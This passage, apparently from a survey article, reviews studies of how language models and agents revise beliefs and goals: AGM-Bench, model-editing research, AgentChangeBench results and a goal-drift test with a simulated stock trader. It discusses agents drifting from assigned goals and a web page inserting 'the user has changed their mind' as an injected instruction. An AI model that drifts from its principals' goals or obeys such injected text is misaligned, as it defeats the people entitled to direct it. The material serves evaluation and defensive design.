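On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning gave up a defeated conclusion only 3.5 percent of the time. Extended thinking almost removed the problem for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a gap of 67 points.

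GPT-5-mini recognized 95.4 percent of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, yet changed its answer after only 20.3 percent of them. When Sadhu and colleagues asked some of the other models about the effect of the evidence first, most of them recognized far fewer of these updates. Gemma-4-31B's figure fell from 97.0 to 26.4 percent. The correct labels therefore depended partly on the model having just reconsidered its conclusion, so a high recognition rate does not establish that a model understands the evidence and fails only to act on it.

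These studies suggest that whether a language model revises too readily or too reluctantly depends on the task. In Park and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B changed its choice of candidate every time it should have, and often when it should not have. On ProofWriter, it gave the right new answer only 15.4 percent of the time. Dhanda likewise found that it never revised correctly when a ProofWriter conclusion lost its support. A general instruction to be more open to new evidence could therefore improve a model's answers on one task and worsen them on another.

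*AGM-Bench* tests models against the AGM postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. Seven leading models usually accepted the new sentence (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency). They systematically violated Inclusion, which forbids adding beliefs that the new sentence and the old beliefs don't support. They also failed to keep unrelated beliefs stable, a requirement closer to Parikh's extra postulate than to the original eight.

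After repeated revisions, models both held on to beliefs they had been told to retract and dropped others that the new evidence didn't affect. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. *Contextual Belief Management in Large Language Models*, by Xu, Xu and colleagues, adds a third fault, letting irrelevant information affect the answer, and reports severe failures of all three kinds in several models.

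### Changing a fact in the weights

A correction in the context is lost when the context is gone, so developers who want a permanent correction can try to edit the model's weights. In research on model editing, a fact usually consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lab 2", "is on floor" and "3". Researchers adjust the weights, for example with a little further training, until the model answers "5" instead of "3" when asked which floor Lab 2 is on.

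Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. The main one is that nobody has specified which other answers should change after an edit. If Lab 2 is now on floor 5, the model should presumably give a different route to it. Whether the lab's refrigerator and the neighboring Lab 3 have moved too depends on why the lab moved, which the edit doesn't state. In the paper's example, a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so a researcher grading the edited model has no agreed answer to compare it with. AGM doesn't settle this either, because it takes the ordering of possible worlds as given.

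The right answer after an edit also depends on what the model believed before it, because two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A strange answer could therefore come from a bad edit or from an odd belief the model already had. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked which was the cause.

They also doubt that language models have beliefs that developers can edit in this way. A model may express different beliefs depending on whom it is imitating, which makes it unclear whose beliefs an edit should change. It is also not obvious why training a model on one question and answer should trigger whatever process it uses to revise its beliefs.

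To get a definite standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

Tests on ordinary models gave similar results. RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, checks whether editing one fact changes the related facts that should change and leaves the others unchanged. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that edit the weights scored below 50 percent on these ripple effects, and that methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better. An agent is therefore more likely to update related facts when it is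 told a new fact than when its weights are edited, at least while the message is still in its context.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same benchmark to models that produce text by filling in masked words. When an edit took hold, these models scored 51 to 73 percent on preserving other facts about the same subject, compared with 41 to 65 percent for two families of ordinary models. The scores aren't fairly comparable because different edits took hold in each case, from as few as 18 out of 100 to as many as 99. They still show that a model can give the new answer correctly and get neighboring facts wrong.

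### Customers with a new request

A new goal can be clear and still come at an awkward moment. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents handle new goals in 315 customer-service tasks (165 in retail, 100 in airlines and 50 in banking). A language model plays a customer with one of five personalities and a scripted list of goals that the agent never sees. A bank customer might prove their identity, ask about recent transactions and then dispute a charge. The customer moves to the next goal at a natural point, such as when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

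| Metric | How the researchers calculate it |
|---|---|
| Task success | 45 percent for taking the right actions, 30 percent for following policy and similar requirements, 25 percent for giving the customer the required information |
| Tool-use efficiency | 60 percent for tool calls that run successfully, 40 percent for calls with valid inputs |
| Redundancy | The share of tool calls that repeat a recent call or call the same function too often at once |
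| Recovery time | The number of turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal |

If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and the agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, uses a relevant tool at turn 13 and succeeds at turn 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The benchmark counts a shift as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. The table covers the newly written airline and retail tasks and all the banking tasks.

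| Domain | Model | Task success (%) | Shifts recovered (%) | Redundant tool calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5 | 92.2 | 13.5 |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9 | 79.2 | 24.1 |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | Not measured | 17.6 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.6 | 91.8 | 75.9 |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 53.5 | 66.5 |
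| Banking | GPT-4o | 51.3 | 79.3 | 61.5 |
| Banking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5 | 58.5 | 71.8 |
| Banking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9 | 57.7 | 58.7 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and sometimes differ from those in the main text. For example, the main text gives Gemini a recovery rate of 48.6 percent on the new airline tasks, but according to the appendix, the researchers didn't have enough credits to measure it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models, so the figures describe agents from 2025 and don't show how current ones perform.

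Recovery rates can also make agents look more successful than they are, because an agent that acknowledges a new goal but never achieves it can still count as having recovered. That may partly explain how GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of the airline shifts with a task success score of only 59.5 percent. Efficiency scores were above 95 percent throughout because they measure whether each call works, not whether it was needed. In retail, GPT-4o's calls nearly always ran correctly, but nine in ten were redundant.

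Many of the goal shifts are easy to handle. In one example, the customer asks in the first message to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, so the agent knows both scripted goals from the start. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that customers often state their new goals explicitly and that the tasks don't include conflicts between goals. The benchmark therefore barely tests cases where an agent must abandon a half-finished task, which is where the choice between single-minded and open-minded commitment strategies matters.

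### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent can also change its goal when it shouldn't. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) uses a simulated stock trader to measure goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. The agent's standing instructions set a goal that favors one group of stocks, while a competing goal favors another. In one example, the first group includes RUN, a solar company, and the second includes EOG, an oil producer.

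The researchers score two kinds of drift. An agent drifts through action if it buys stocks from the wrong group, or saves its money when its goal calls for investing. In some runs, the agent must first pursue a different goal as a means to its main one. It drifts through inaction if, after this phase ends, it fails to sell the stocks it bought for the earlier goal. Counting only purchases would miss agents that keep a subgoal after it stops being useful.

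Beliefs can drift in a similar way. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's stated beliefs and behavior before and after it has taken in a lot of material. The study separates deliberate persuasion by another agent from material the model encounters while reading or doing research, since a model's views can shift even when nobody is arguing with it. *BeliefShift* (2026) classifies a change as revision if outside evidence caused it, and as drift if it came from the model's own bias, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

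This distinction doesn't carry over directly to goals, because an observation can't show that a goal is false. For goals, the closest thing to evidence is an instruction from someone entitled to give it. The courier should stop if the ward cancels an order. But if it loses track of the order after a long conversation about lifts, its goal has drifted.

The position paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate mechanisms for keeping a goal and revising it. A fast loop repeats the original task in the agent's context, keeps an explicit list of goals and checks for signs of drift. If the agent keeps drifting despite these corrections, a slower loop reconsiders the goal itself and can ask a human for clarification.

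Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5, in which a reminder had less effect as the model took more turns, give some support to the fast loop. But repeating the original task does harm if someone has legitimately replaced it. The slower loop may miss the change because it responds mainly to persistent trouble, and a courier can deliver an unwanted sample without any trouble. The agent therefore needs a way for a valid cancellation to change the goal that the fast loop protects.

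### Who may change the goal

AgentChangeBench rewards an agent for taking up a new goal, while the stock-trading test penalizes it for doing so. Both scoring rules suit their settings, because an agent must accept a change from someone entitled to make it and resist the same words from anyone else. It therefore needs a rule that considers the source of a message as well as its content.

| Message | Source | What the courier should do |
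|---|---|---|
| "Don't take the sample to Lab 2" | The ward that ordered the delivery | Drop the delivery |
| "Don't take the sample to Lab 2" | A visitor in the corridor | Keep going |
| "The ward has canceled the delivery" | A porter | Check with the ward |
| "Throw away the other ward's sample" | The ward that ordered the delivery | Refuse |

Credibility-limited revision, as in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), also lets an agent refuse an input, because it does not require Success, the rule that an agent must accept every input. But the agent's decision depends only on the input sentence, so it would treat the first two rows alike.

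The porter has no authority over the order but is reporting a fact about someone who does. The courier can treat this report as evidence, just as it would a report about the lift. If the courier's commitment is relativized in Cohen and Levesque's sense, it can stop once it has good enough evidence that the ward no longer wants the delivery. A quick call to the ward would settle whether it does. The last row shows that a ward's authority is limited, since it can cancel its own order but can't dispose of another ward's sample.

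A source's authority to set goals is also separate from its reliability about facts. The porter may know more than anyone about the lifts and still have no say in what the courier delivers. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, the people who wrote the prompts were entitled to set the task, but they wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. An agent that gives a source a single level of trust for both facts and goals will get one of these cases wrong.

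The older theories already contain part of a rule about sources. A stranger can't cancel the ward's order to Shapiro and colleagues' agent, but can add a new one that doesn't conflict with it. Their agent also knows who made each request. A language model, by contrast, receives its instructions, the user's messages and the contents of web pages as text in one context, and a web page can contain the sentence "the user has changed their mind". The harness can label the source of each piece of text, but the model still has to weigh those labels correctly.

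Some of Sadhu and colleagues' questions come close to testing whether a model considers a source's authority when it revises facts. In these questions, two sources make competing claims, and the model has to follow the one with the higher priority. The goal shifts in AgentChangeBench all come from the customer, so an agent that obeyed everyone would not score any lower. A test of authority would have to put the same request in the customer's message in some runs and in a document the agent opens in others, and score the agent on whether it responds differently.
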